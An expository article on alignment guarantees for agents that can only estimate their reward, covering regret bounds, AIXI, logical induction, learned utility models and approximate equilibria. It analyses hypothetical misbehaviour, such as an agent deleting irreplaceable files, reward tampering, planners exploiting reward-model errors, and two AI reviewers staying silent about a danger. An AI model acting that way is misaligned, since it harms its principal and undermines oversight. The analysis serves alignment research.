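# Alignment guarantees for agents that cannot compute their full reward function

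## What does it mean for an agent to compute its reward function?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. An alignment guarantee is a mathematical proof that any agent meeting certain conditions will act acceptably by the standards of its principal, the person or group it acts for. Many guarantees assume that the agent can compute how good each of its options is by its own objective. Except in very small problems, real agents can only estimate this. Whether a guarantee holds without the assumption depends on what the computation involves and how it can go wrong.

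### Agents, rewards and regret

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn to act by trial and error. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so an action that brings a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 5. The full reward function is the complete rule that determines how good every outcome is according to the agent's objective, including any parts the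 agent cannot work out.

Suppose a company uses a software agent to free space on a crowded server. The agent can delete a batch of old files (action A), compress them (action B), or ask an administrator. Deleting frees the most space, which is worth 10 to the company, but it also destroys the only copies of some records that an auditor will want, a loss of 30. Compressing is worth 6. Asking is worth 5, because the administrator will recommend compression but the question takes some of her time.

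| Option | Visible reward | Hidden reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | 10 | −30 | −20 |
| B: compress | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that sees only the visible column picks A and gets −20, when it could have had 6. Its regret is 26, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best available one by the true objective. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) applies the same idea to whole policies, where regret is the shortfall in expected return relative to an optimal policy. It prefers regret to raw return as a design target because regret per step falls as the agent learns, which makes a bound on regret easier to interpret.

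Asking would have had a regret of only 1. The company could tolerate either B or a question, so a guarantee for this agent is useful as long as it rules out A, even if it doesn't ensure the best action.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) is a good example of the form a guarantee takes. In it, a user, Alice, consults AI models that may not share her aims. The first result assumes that a perfectly aligned model could lead Alice to exactly the right action. A later theorem weakens this assumption, so that a perfectly aligned model need only help her learn roughly what each action is worth. It also allows her to choose with some randomness, favouring the actions that look better. Under a further condition on the information involved, she still does nearly as well as possible, and the theorem gives an explicit bound on the utility she loses in terms of alignment error, estimation error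 and the randomness of her choice.

An idealised agent evaluates, predicts and chooses without error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the simplest model of such an agent as a single operation, arg max, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action that scores highest. The agent must have that function before it starts. An agent inside the world it is trying to change is smaller than that world, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this alone breaks a number of theoretical guarantees, because the truth is no longer among the hypotheses that the agent can consider. A bounded agent, one with limited computation, memory or data, is always in this position.

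### Scoring, predicting and searching

For a single decision, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · R(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and R(o) is the reward for that outcome. The agent should take the action with the largest V(a). "Computing the reward function" can refer to three separate pieces of work here. One is scoring, which means finding R(o) for an outcome already in view: given that the records are gone, how bad is that? Another is predicting, or finding P(o | a): will deletion destroy anything that exists nowhere else? There remains the search through all the available actions for the one with the highest value. With three options the search is trivial. With every possible subset of forty million files it is hopeless, at least by brute force.

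*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that plan with a learned model, and it separates the same parts: a transition function that predicts what happens next, a reward function, and planning that uses both.

An agent can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. Most people can see whether a Rubik's cube is solved and predict the result of each turn, but they cannot find the sequence of turns that solves it. With a new medical treatment, the hard part is prediction, since a patient's five-year survival is easy to score once the five years are over. The buyer of a large computer program may have all of its code and still be unable to score it, because it may contain a security flaw that the buyer cannot find.

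Scoring and predicting together produce the agent's estimate of V(a) for each option. Evaluation error is the gap between this estimate and the value that the full reward function gives. Planning error is the loss from failing to find the best option by the agent's own estimates. A theorem whose only stated assumption is that the agent "knows its reward function" may also depend on the unstated assumption that both errors are zero. This is a strong assumption because, as Murphy notes, the agent usually does not know how its environment behaves, and if it does know but sees only part of the current state, computing the optimal policy exactly is "wildly intractable".

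### Why part of the reward stays hidden

The table does not explain why the −30 is hidden. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The agent may not know that the company values the records. Reinforcement learning normally starts from this kind of ignorance. In the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, the agent initially knows the possible states and actions but not the dynamics or the reward function, and has to learn from the rewards it receives. More data usually helps, but not always. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies a system that must pick good responses to prompts, knowing only that the reward function belongs to some class. Suppose there is a list of prompts, each with two candidate responses, and the class is so rich that every pattern of good and bad responses along the list fits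 some reward function in it. Feedback on one prompt then carries no information about the others, and the system can only guess at random on a prompt it has not seen. If the class allows such lists of any length, no finite training sample is enough. Learning what a principal values therefore requires some prior restriction on what those values could be.

A different obstacle is that the reward function may take too much computation to evaluate. The company may have a clear written policy on which records to keep, and the agent may have a copy, but checking forty million files against it would take longer than the job allows. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* includes this kind of limit in the problem itself, requiring the agent to maximise expected return subject to constraints on memory and on computation per time step. The remedy in this case is more computing power or an approximation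 that needs less of it.

An agent can also know a rule exactly and still be unable to compute it, because some rules are uncomputable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. For example, if programs may use unlimited time and memory, no program can always determine whether any software on the server will ever try to open a deleted file. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) includes a theorem about a gatekeeper that knows exactly which operation an agent must not perform and may read the agent's code, so the remaining obstacle is "computational, not informational". The theorem applies to checkers that must always give a correct answer, not to those that may decline to answer.

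The last possibility is that the agent has no internal representation of its reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes model-free reinforcement learning as learning the best action for each state directly from interaction, without a model of the environment. The finished policy can run without any stored trace of the rewards used in training. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) warns against equating a system's incentives with the objective that its training optimised. He observes that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that it would be wrong to conclude that a human has an incentive to maximise it.

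More data or better hardware would do little for an agent in this last condition, because it has no estimate to improve. Its designers would have to change the agent itself. Results about approximation apply only to agents in the other three conditions, where an estimate is meaningful even when the agent cannot compute the exact value.

### Trying and failing

Christiano's essay distinguishes an agent that makes mistakes from an agent with the wrong goal. He calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so a better-informed assistant would be more useful to H but no more aligned. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it is trying to do "what H wants",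 even though it is wrong about what H wants.

The same reasoning applies to asking questions. An aligned assistant decides whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the interruption would be. It can get this wrong too, and fail to ask when it should.

In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the contrasting case of a system working at cross purposes to humanity, which perhaps wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humans want to flourish.

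On the company's server, the two kinds of agent can be indistinguishable for a while. One is trying to do what the company wants but has not noticed that the records matter, while the other wants only free disk space. Both delete the files, and both have a regret of 26. Better information corrects only the first agent's behaviour. If both are told about the audit, the first will compress the files instead, and the second will still delete them.

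A mathematical bound does not always capture this difference. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents human values with a function f and the agent's values with a function g. In its scenario, researchers cannot ensure that g equals f, so they deploy the agent if g passes some test of similarity to f. If the test guaranteed that g was within some distance of f on every option, the loss from maximising g would have the same upper bound whether g was a sincere but faulty estimate of f or a separate goal that the agent would never give up. The two cases lead to different behaviour later, when the agent learns something new.

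The line between them is not always sharp. An agent might infer the company's wishes from a bad theory of how administrators behave, and arrive at an objective with almost no connection to what anyone there wants. One could describe it as trying to help and being very wrong, or as pursuing something else. Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI system. He also notes that the question of alignment may not be meaningful at very low capabilities, such as for an assistant that cannot recognise H. A guarantee about behaviour requires both good motives and enough accuracy for those motives to have the right effect.

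### How accurate the estimates have to be

In the server example, the agent's estimate does not need to be very accurate. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the batch containing irreplaceable records. It then values deletion at 10 − 30p, which is below 6, the value of compressing, whenever p exceeds 2/15, or about 13%. An agent that puts the odds at six to one against any harm therefore still does not delete the files, and it does not need to establish whether the records are there. If the loss were 300 instead of 30, a probability of just over 1 in 75 would be enough. The agent that looks only at visible reward fails because it acts as if p were zero.

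There is also a general bound that makes no mention of probabilities of harm. Write V(a) for the true value of an option and W(a) for the agent's estimate of it, and suppose that every estimate is within e of the truth. Let b be the option that is really best and c the one the agent chooses, because c has the highest estimate. Then

V(b) ≤ W(b) + e ≤ W(c) + e ≤ V(c) + 2e.

The first inequality holds because the estimate of b is at most e too low, the middle one because the agent chose c over b, and the last because the estimate of c is at most e too high. So the agent's regret is at most 2e. The bound is 2e rather than e because the agent can underestimate the best option and overestimate the chosen one, each by up to e.

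In the example, A has a true value of −20 and B has a true value of 6, so choosing A means a regret of 26. If every estimate is off by less than 13, regret must stay below 26, so the agent cannot choose A. Its estimate for A stays below −7, and its estimate for B stays above −7. At an error of exactly 13, the two estimates can tie. The margin is the difference in true value between the best acceptable option and the best unacceptable one, which is 26 here. In general, an agent avoids every unacceptable option if its evaluation error is less than half the margin.

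This condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. The agent that put the odds at six to one against harm valued deletion at about 5.7, when the true figure was −20. Its error was nearly 26, twice what the rule permits, but it still chose correctly because its estimates for B and for asking were exact. The exact condition is that the agent's estimate for A is lower than its estimate for at least one other option. This depends on the differences between the errors, not their size, so an agent that overrates everything by 100 still chooses correctly. The worst-case rule assumes nothing about the direction of the errors, so it has to allow for A being overrated and B underrated by the full amount. The rule can therefore be used when nobody knows the direction of the errors, but an agent that fails it may still choose correctly.

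Planning error simply adds on. If the agent settles for an option whose estimate is within h of the highest, the middle step of the derivation loses h, and regret is at most 2e + h. With an evaluation error of 10 on the server, the agent could tolerate any planning error below 6. (Over many steps the multiplier on e can be far larger than 2, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out.)

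In *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) use the one-step argument to work out how much data an agent needs. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the agent has n options with unknown average payoffs and can learn about them only by trying them. Their simplest method tries each option often enough that the estimated averages are probably all within ε/2 of the true ones, then picks the option with the highest estimate. An option more than ε below the best can be picked only if its estimate is more than ε/2 too high or the best option's estimate is more than ε/2 too low, so the chosen option is within ε of the best with high probability. Another method discards options as soon as they look clearly inferior, and the number of trials it needs for each option is roughly proportional to one over the square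 of that option's distance from the best. Deletion is 26 below compression and asking the administrator is 1 below, so by that measure, learning to avoid the disastrous deletion takes several hundred times less data than learning whether to ask.

An agent with low regret can still overestimate the value of the option it chooses. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an option picked for its high estimate will on average be worth less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In its illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The agent has no regret, since the options are equally good, but the highest estimate averages 0.85 and the agent gets zero. An agent's confidence in its chosen option is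 therefore weak evidence that its evaluation error is small.

Both the data requirement and the unbiased estimates depend on experience reflecting the full reward. If the auditor arrives a year after the deletion, or the penalty never reaches the agent's records, more trials improve only the agent's estimate of the visible column. The agent becomes very sure that deletion is worth 10, but its error stays at 30.

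## Can an agent compute the objectives that people want it to have?

If the auditor's penalty did reach the server agent's records promptly, every reward would arrive as a number, and the agent would never have to score an outcome itself. It would still have to predict the results of its actions and search for the best course of action. No computer can do both for an agent that knows nothing about its environment in advance.

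### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an agent that could learn to do well in almost any environment. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It starts with a hypothesis for roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Usually the weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. Hypotheses that predict badly lose weight as evidence comes in. To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations. It averages over what the environment might do, assumes that it will act optimally at each later step, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less so that the total stays finite.

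No program can compute AIXI's actions exactly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. If such a program existed, someone could build an environment that runs it, gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes the actions the program outputs, and gives reward 1 at every step once the agent deviates. Because this environment is itself a program, AIXI assigns it some positive weight w at the start, and that weight never falls because the environment correctly predicts everything AIXI observes. As AIXI keeps receiving no reward, the value it expects from its own policy eventually falls below w. The expected value of deviating is still at least w, because this environment alone contributes that much. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

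Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when the guesses have become accurate. Harder problems can't be solved even this way. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it.

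Hutter's original definition of AIXI fails this test when the horizon is infinite, for two reasons. First, a program can eventually confirm that one action is better than another, but if two actions are exactly equal, it may compare them forever. Second, some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, which means that the environment they describe ends. The original definition counts rewards only in futures that continue forever, and no finite amount of checking can confirm that a future does. The definition can also recommend strange choices. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the tiny reward because it doesn't count rewards in a future that ends.

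Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment later ends. The table gives their upper bounds for an infinite horizon, measured in levels of difficulty beyond limit computable.

| What the agent needs | Original definition | Revised definition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best policy | at most one level beyond | limit computable |
| A policy within ε of the best | at most one level beyond | limit computable |
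| An exactly optimal policy | at most two levels beyond | at most one level beyond |

An agent that accepts a small loss ε avoids the problem of ties. It estimates each action's value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. For a single choice, its regret is then at most ε, by the earlier 2e bound. If the agent also knows its environment and knows that the environment never ends, near-optimal behaviour is computable, because the agent can ignore all rewards after the point where they add up to less than ε/2. Most of the difficulty in computing AIXI's behaviour therefore comes from the enormous range of environments it considers possible.

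Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero over time. But the 2e bound gives a guarantee only if e is known. The error in a limit-computable agent's estimate will eventually vanish, but no general method can determine how large it is at any given moment.

### When expected utility exists

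Leike and Hutter assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, the expected value AIXI is supposed to maximise may not exist. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, with no upper limit. A short program can describe an environment containing an astronomically large number of them, and making the program slightly longer can increase that number by far more than it reduces the program's weight.

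De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that expected utility converges for a computable utility function only if the function is bounded. The proof assumes that the agent gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its evidence, and that these probabilities shrink no faster than some computable rate. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs when the agent tries a given action. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. If the utility function is unbounded, infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least 1, in absolute value, to the sum that defines expected utility, so the sum never converges.

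*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. If utility depends on what the agent perceives and has no computable upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. The agent then has no basis for preferring one policy to another, and regret has no meaning. De Blanc notes that the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, although an agent close to its upper bound will hardly care about further gains. Designers could also exclude some computable environments from consideration. An uncomputable utility function can work too. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite.

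In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward signal with any continuous utility function of its whole history. "Continuous" here means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. They show that a best policy then exists, but that there may not be one without continuity. Their example is an agent that can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. The agent should press eventually, but it would always get a higher reward by waiting one more step.

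Using a more general utility function also requires deciding how to treat hypotheses that stop making predictions. The end of the predictions can be taken to mean that the agent dies, or that the hypothesis does not specify what comes next, in which case the agent can consider every way the future might continue and assume the worst. The choice affects behaviour. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's environments, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. If the ending means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the ending means that the future is unspecified, the worst possible continuation still gives 1 per step, because that is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking the risk is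 then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, it can do the same for the value of the best policy. Its estimates are never too high but may be too low by an unknown amount. Under the death reading, even this kind of approximation may be impossible when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their result does not directly improve on the earlier ones about near-optimal policies, and that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

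### Planning with a known model

Most planning software starts with much more knowledge than AIXI. It has a finite list of states, the probability of moving from one to another under each action, and the rewards. Complexity theory describes how the computation needed to find the best plan grows with the size of this description.

If the agent always knows which state it is in, the problem is in P, meaning a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. When the horizon is finite, the agent can start at the last step, find the best action in each state, and use the results to find the best actions at the step before, until it reaches the present.

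When the agent sees only part of the state, its plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might make. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a five-step plan has 31 decision points, and there are about two billion such plans. For ten steps, the number of plans has 308 digits. Leike and Hutter report that deciding whether any plan over a finite horizon reaches a given expected value is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated efficiently into this one, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The problem is equally hard when the agent's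 actions only gather information and never change the hidden state.

Several agents with a shared objective and separate observations face a still harder problem. A single agent can work out its plan one branch at a time and reuse the memory. In a team, the best action for one member depends on what the others are doing, and it cannot see which branch they are on, so the branches have to be solved together. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the finite-horizon version is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. In this case it is a proven fact that no method is fast on every instance. (Agents with different objectives also have to find an equilibrium, a cost that some theorists avoid by assuming reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about agents who consult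 the same device.)

Planning with partial observations over an infinite horizon is undecidable even for a single agent, so no program can correctly determine, for every such problem, whether some plan reaches a given value. If later rewards count for less, the agent can still get within ε of the best plan's value by ignoring the distant future, but it must then solve a long finite-horizon problem.

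These are all worst-case results, and many real planning problems have structure that makes them easier. An agent can also search only some of the possibilities and settle for a good plan. The earlier bound on regret allows for the resulting planning error h. But to know how large h is, the agent needs at least an upper limit on the value of the best plan, and in hard cases a useful limit may be almost as difficult to find as the best plan itself.

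### Objectives that nobody can evaluate

In all these problems, someone has already written down the rewards. For very capable agents, several researchers have proposed objectives that depend on what people would want under better conditions than they will ever have. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In 2012 Christiano proposed indirect normativity, which is closer to a formal definition. The AI's objective is to maximise the utility function that a person would write down after reflecting for an extremely long time in a simulation.

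Such proposals are appealing because designers only have to describe a process that they would trust to solve ethics, instead of solving it themselves first. But nobody can run the process. Christiano's agent could have the complete program for the simulation, and so in one sense know its objective exactly, but be unable to find out what the program outputs. Yudkowsky's proposal also doesn't specify an extrapolation procedure precisely enough for anyone to program.

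Training an agent to pursue such an objective is also difficult. Machine learning usually needs examples with correct answers, and here there are none. Asking people what they want is an alternative, but agreeing on an objective can take too many messages. Even if the person in the simulation produced a utility function, it might be impractical to apply. Suppose the function gives a very low score to any document that contains a secret coded message. With good encryption, a document with a message can look exactly like one with random variations in its wording, so an agent that understands the rule perfectly still can't tell which documents break it.

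A defender of these proposals can point out that people pursue goals they cannot evaluate. Someone can devote a career to doing what they would approve of after a lifetime's reflection, and still make sensible decisions. Many of those decisions, such as keeping options open and avoiding irreversible harm, make sense under a wide range of conclusions the person might reach. The server agent might not know how its three options would rank after long reflection, but it could still see that compressing the records keeps them available in case they turn out to matter.

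This defence depends on how well the agent guesses. People's intuitions about unproved mathematical claims come from experience with claims that someone eventually proved or refuted, usually by a fairly short argument. There is little reason to expect those intuitions to work for the output of a simulation that no short argument describes.

### Putting a price on an unknown value

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise account of what makes a good guess about an uncomputed fact. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such guesses. The paper's example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, and probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as it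 is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it had never calculated the digit.

Their alternative works like a stock market. It assigns a price between $0 and $1 to every sentence in a formal language, including sentences about what a particular program will output. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the market's probability for the sentence. Prices change daily, while a slow deductive process, such as a program that lists theorems, adds to the set of proved sentences. The traders are strategies for buying and selling that an efficient program can generate, meaning one whose running time on day n is at most a fixed power of n. Their orders can depend on all past and current prices but must vary smoothly as prices change.

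Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share every day risks a limited amount until the proof appears, and gains 50 cents every day after that. The logical induction criterion rules out such prices. On a given day, a trader's shares have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood that agrees with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if its wealth, calculated from these values, never falls below some fixed level but can rise without limit. A series of prices meets the criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader can exploit it.

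Traders can improve the prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose traders can prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proved alone, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only when a proof appeared would estimate whether sentences are provable rather than true. A logical inductor still gives sensible probabilities to sentences that can never be proved, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 in the limit.

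Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines more of them into one large trader every day. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because traders' orders are required to vary smoothly with prices. Without that requirement, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other.

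These probabilities have many desirable properties. If an efficient program generates a list of theorems, the market eventually prices each new one close to $1, often long before anyone could prove it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors "outpace their underlying deductive process". When no efficient method can find a pattern in a series of claims, the prices approach the frequency with which the claims are true. For example, the market gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit of π is 7. The prices also yield expected values for unknown quantities, so an agent could estimate the score that Christiano's simulated person would give each option and choose the option with the highest estimate.

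On the server, though, knowing the right frequency may not be enough. Suppose one batch in ten contains irreplaceable records and no efficient test can identify those batches. A logical inductor would settle on a probability of about 10% for each batch, which is below the 2/15 threshold above which compressing is better than deleting. The agent would therefore delete every batch, with a regret of 26 for one batch in ten. This is the best it can do on average with what it knows, but a guarantee that it never destroys irreplaceable records would be false.

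The more basic limitation is that the criterion concerns only the long run. Someone could replace a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first million days, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the prices will be sensible on the day an agent has to act.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, in general, how long to wait before trusting a price. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level below $1, a day after which the sentence's price must be above that level if the sentence is provable. One could then determine whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a level that the price fails to exceed on some day after the calculated one, which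 would show that no proof exists. One of the searches must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence always settles somewhere below $1. This contradicts the known result that no program can decide provability for every sentence.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of uncertainty about logical facts. It is extremely slow and includes no method for identifying which questions are worth thinking about. An agent that had to choose between deletion and compression by Friday could not use it to bound its evaluation error.

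### Learned utility models

An agent in the physical world also has to connect its objective to what it observes. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard responds to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's argument that a reward-seeking agent would tamper with its own observations if it could, because faking a maximum reward signal is easier than earning one. Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Since the model doesn't exist when designers write the utility function, they have to describe what they care about, perhaps with text and pictures of particular people, and the agent has to find the parts of its model that match. Hibbard accepts that this is impossible if the designers know nothing about the environment, and that even in the physical world the agent may find no match.

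Beren Millidge goes further in *AGI will have learnt utility functions* (2023), a post he wrote at the AI company Conjecture, and argues that designers cannot build a fixed utility function for a complex goal into an agent. His example is an agent meant to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. If its utility depends on what it observes, its designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through its sensors, and the agent will lose utility whenever it looks away from the paperclips to make more. If its utility depends on its internal picture of the world, the designers have to know in advance how a far more advanced system will represent paperclips, and the function may break when the agent revises that picture. Millidge concludes that capable agents will learn a utility model from examples of situations and their values, although he admits that he cannot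 prove it. Chess and Go are exceptions because their rules define winning exactly, but Go programs such as AlphaGo still rely on a learned estimate of how good each position is.

A learned reward model has some advantages for alignment. Developers can correct it with new data after deployment, and Millidge expects it to improve along with the agent's other abilities, because both would use the same kind of neural network. But the model can also learn the wrong lesson from its examples, or drift as the agent has new experiences. And a planner that searches for the highest predicted reward tends to find situations where the model is wrong, because finding an error in the model is often easier than doing the task well. Millidge thinks this would limit a badly aligned agent, because its actions would become incoherent rather than effectively pursue some alien goal.

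Millidge uses AIXI as his example of an agent with a fixed utility function. One commenter objected that AIXI has no such function and instead learns to predict a reward signal, but added that this does not affect the main argument.

It is less clear that incoherent behaviour would be harmless. Millidge suggests that if a utility model correctly estimated its own uncertainty in unfamiliar situations, the agent would have almost no preference between actions, which he considers "almost certainly safe". But whether indifference is safe depends on how many of the available actions are harmful. In the server example, an agent with no preference between its three options would delete the files a third of the time, for an expected result of −3.

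The argument also does not establish whether an agent would treat its learned model as an estimate of a fixed objective, such as the result of a long reflection, or as the objective itself. As with the well-meaning agent on the server, only an agent that treats the model as an estimate has a reason to want the model's errors corrected.

His expectation that the utility model will keep pace with the agent's other abilities is also open to doubt. He concedes that it could fail with too few examples of what people value. Later observations usually reveal an agent's wrong predictions about the world, but they may never reveal its mistakes about how much people value something, as when the auditor's penalty never reaches the server agent.

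## Do equilibrium results hold when players cannot compute their payoffs?

The best action for an AI system often depends on what other systems and people do. Several alignment guarantees therefore apply to games, such as those between a person and a machine she can switch off, between a principal and the agents it delegates to, or between companies whose models compete for users. Under many of these guarantees, the person does well in every equilibrium.

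A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Write uᵢ(s) for player i's expected payoff when everyone follows the strategies in s, and uᵢ(t, s) for its payoff if it alone switches to strategy t. Then s is an equilibrium if

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(t, s)

for every player i and every alternative t. A strategy can be random, like choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. The inequality compares exact payoffs and leaves no room for error. When two strategies are almost equally good, a tiny mistake can change which one a player prefers, and that can change what everyone else should do.

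### Approximate equilibrium

Suppose the players can only estimate their payoffs, and every estimate vᵢ is within e of the true payoff uᵢ. If s is an equilibrium of the game with estimated payoffs, then for any alternative t,

uᵢ(s) ≥ vᵢ(s) − e ≥ vᵢ(t, s) − e ≥ uᵢ(t, s) − 2e.

The first and last steps hold because the estimates are within e of the true payoffs, and the middle step holds because s is an equilibrium of the estimated game. No player can gain more than 2e by switching strategies, so s is a 2e-approximate equilibrium of the true game. This is the earlier bound for one agent, applied to each player with the others' strategies fixed.

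The result limits how much each player could gain by switching. It does not limit how far the outcome is from an exact equilibrium. Suppose the company asks two AI models to review the plan to delete its files. Each model can report the danger or stay silent, and their developers' commercial interests give the models these payoffs:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Payoff to model 1 | Payoff to model 2 | Payoff to the company |
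|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| reports | silent | 10.1 | 0 | 6 |
| silent | reports | 0 | 10.1 | 6 |
| reports | reports | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 |

Reporting gives each model a payoff 0.1 higher than silence, whatever the other model does. In the only exact equilibrium, both models report, and the company compresses the files and gets 6. But if both stay silent, neither can gain more than 0.1 by reporting, so silence is a 0.1-approximate equilibrium, and the company gets −20. Estimation errors of 0.05 are enough to produce this outcome, because a model that underestimates the payoff from reporting by 0.05 and overestimates the payoff from silence by 0.05 estimates the same payoff for both. A theorem stating that the company is safe in every exact equilibrium would be true here but would offer very little protection.

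Errors below 0.05 would be harmless in this game. In any finite game, approximate equilibria get closer to exact ones as the permitted gain shrinks to zero, but the accuracy needed depends on the game. If reporting had a payoff advantage of only 0.001, the models would have to be a hundred times more accurate.

Some guarantees hold up much better when players only get close to equilibrium. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods that treat a language model as one player in a contest to produce the response people prefer. In the basic version, the equilibrium model wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival. A quantity called the duality gap measures how far a model is from equilibrium. Because the contest is symmetric, a model with a gap of g wins at least (1 − g)/2 of the time, which is 45% for a gap of 0.1. This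 guarantee weakens gradually because it concerns the same payoff that the players are trying to maximise, whereas the guarantee in the reviewers' game concerned the company's payoff, which neither model was maximising. However, measuring the gap exactly requires a hard search for the strongest possible rival.

### Finding an equilibrium

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players can randomise. His proof gives no fast method of finding one. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 proof by Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

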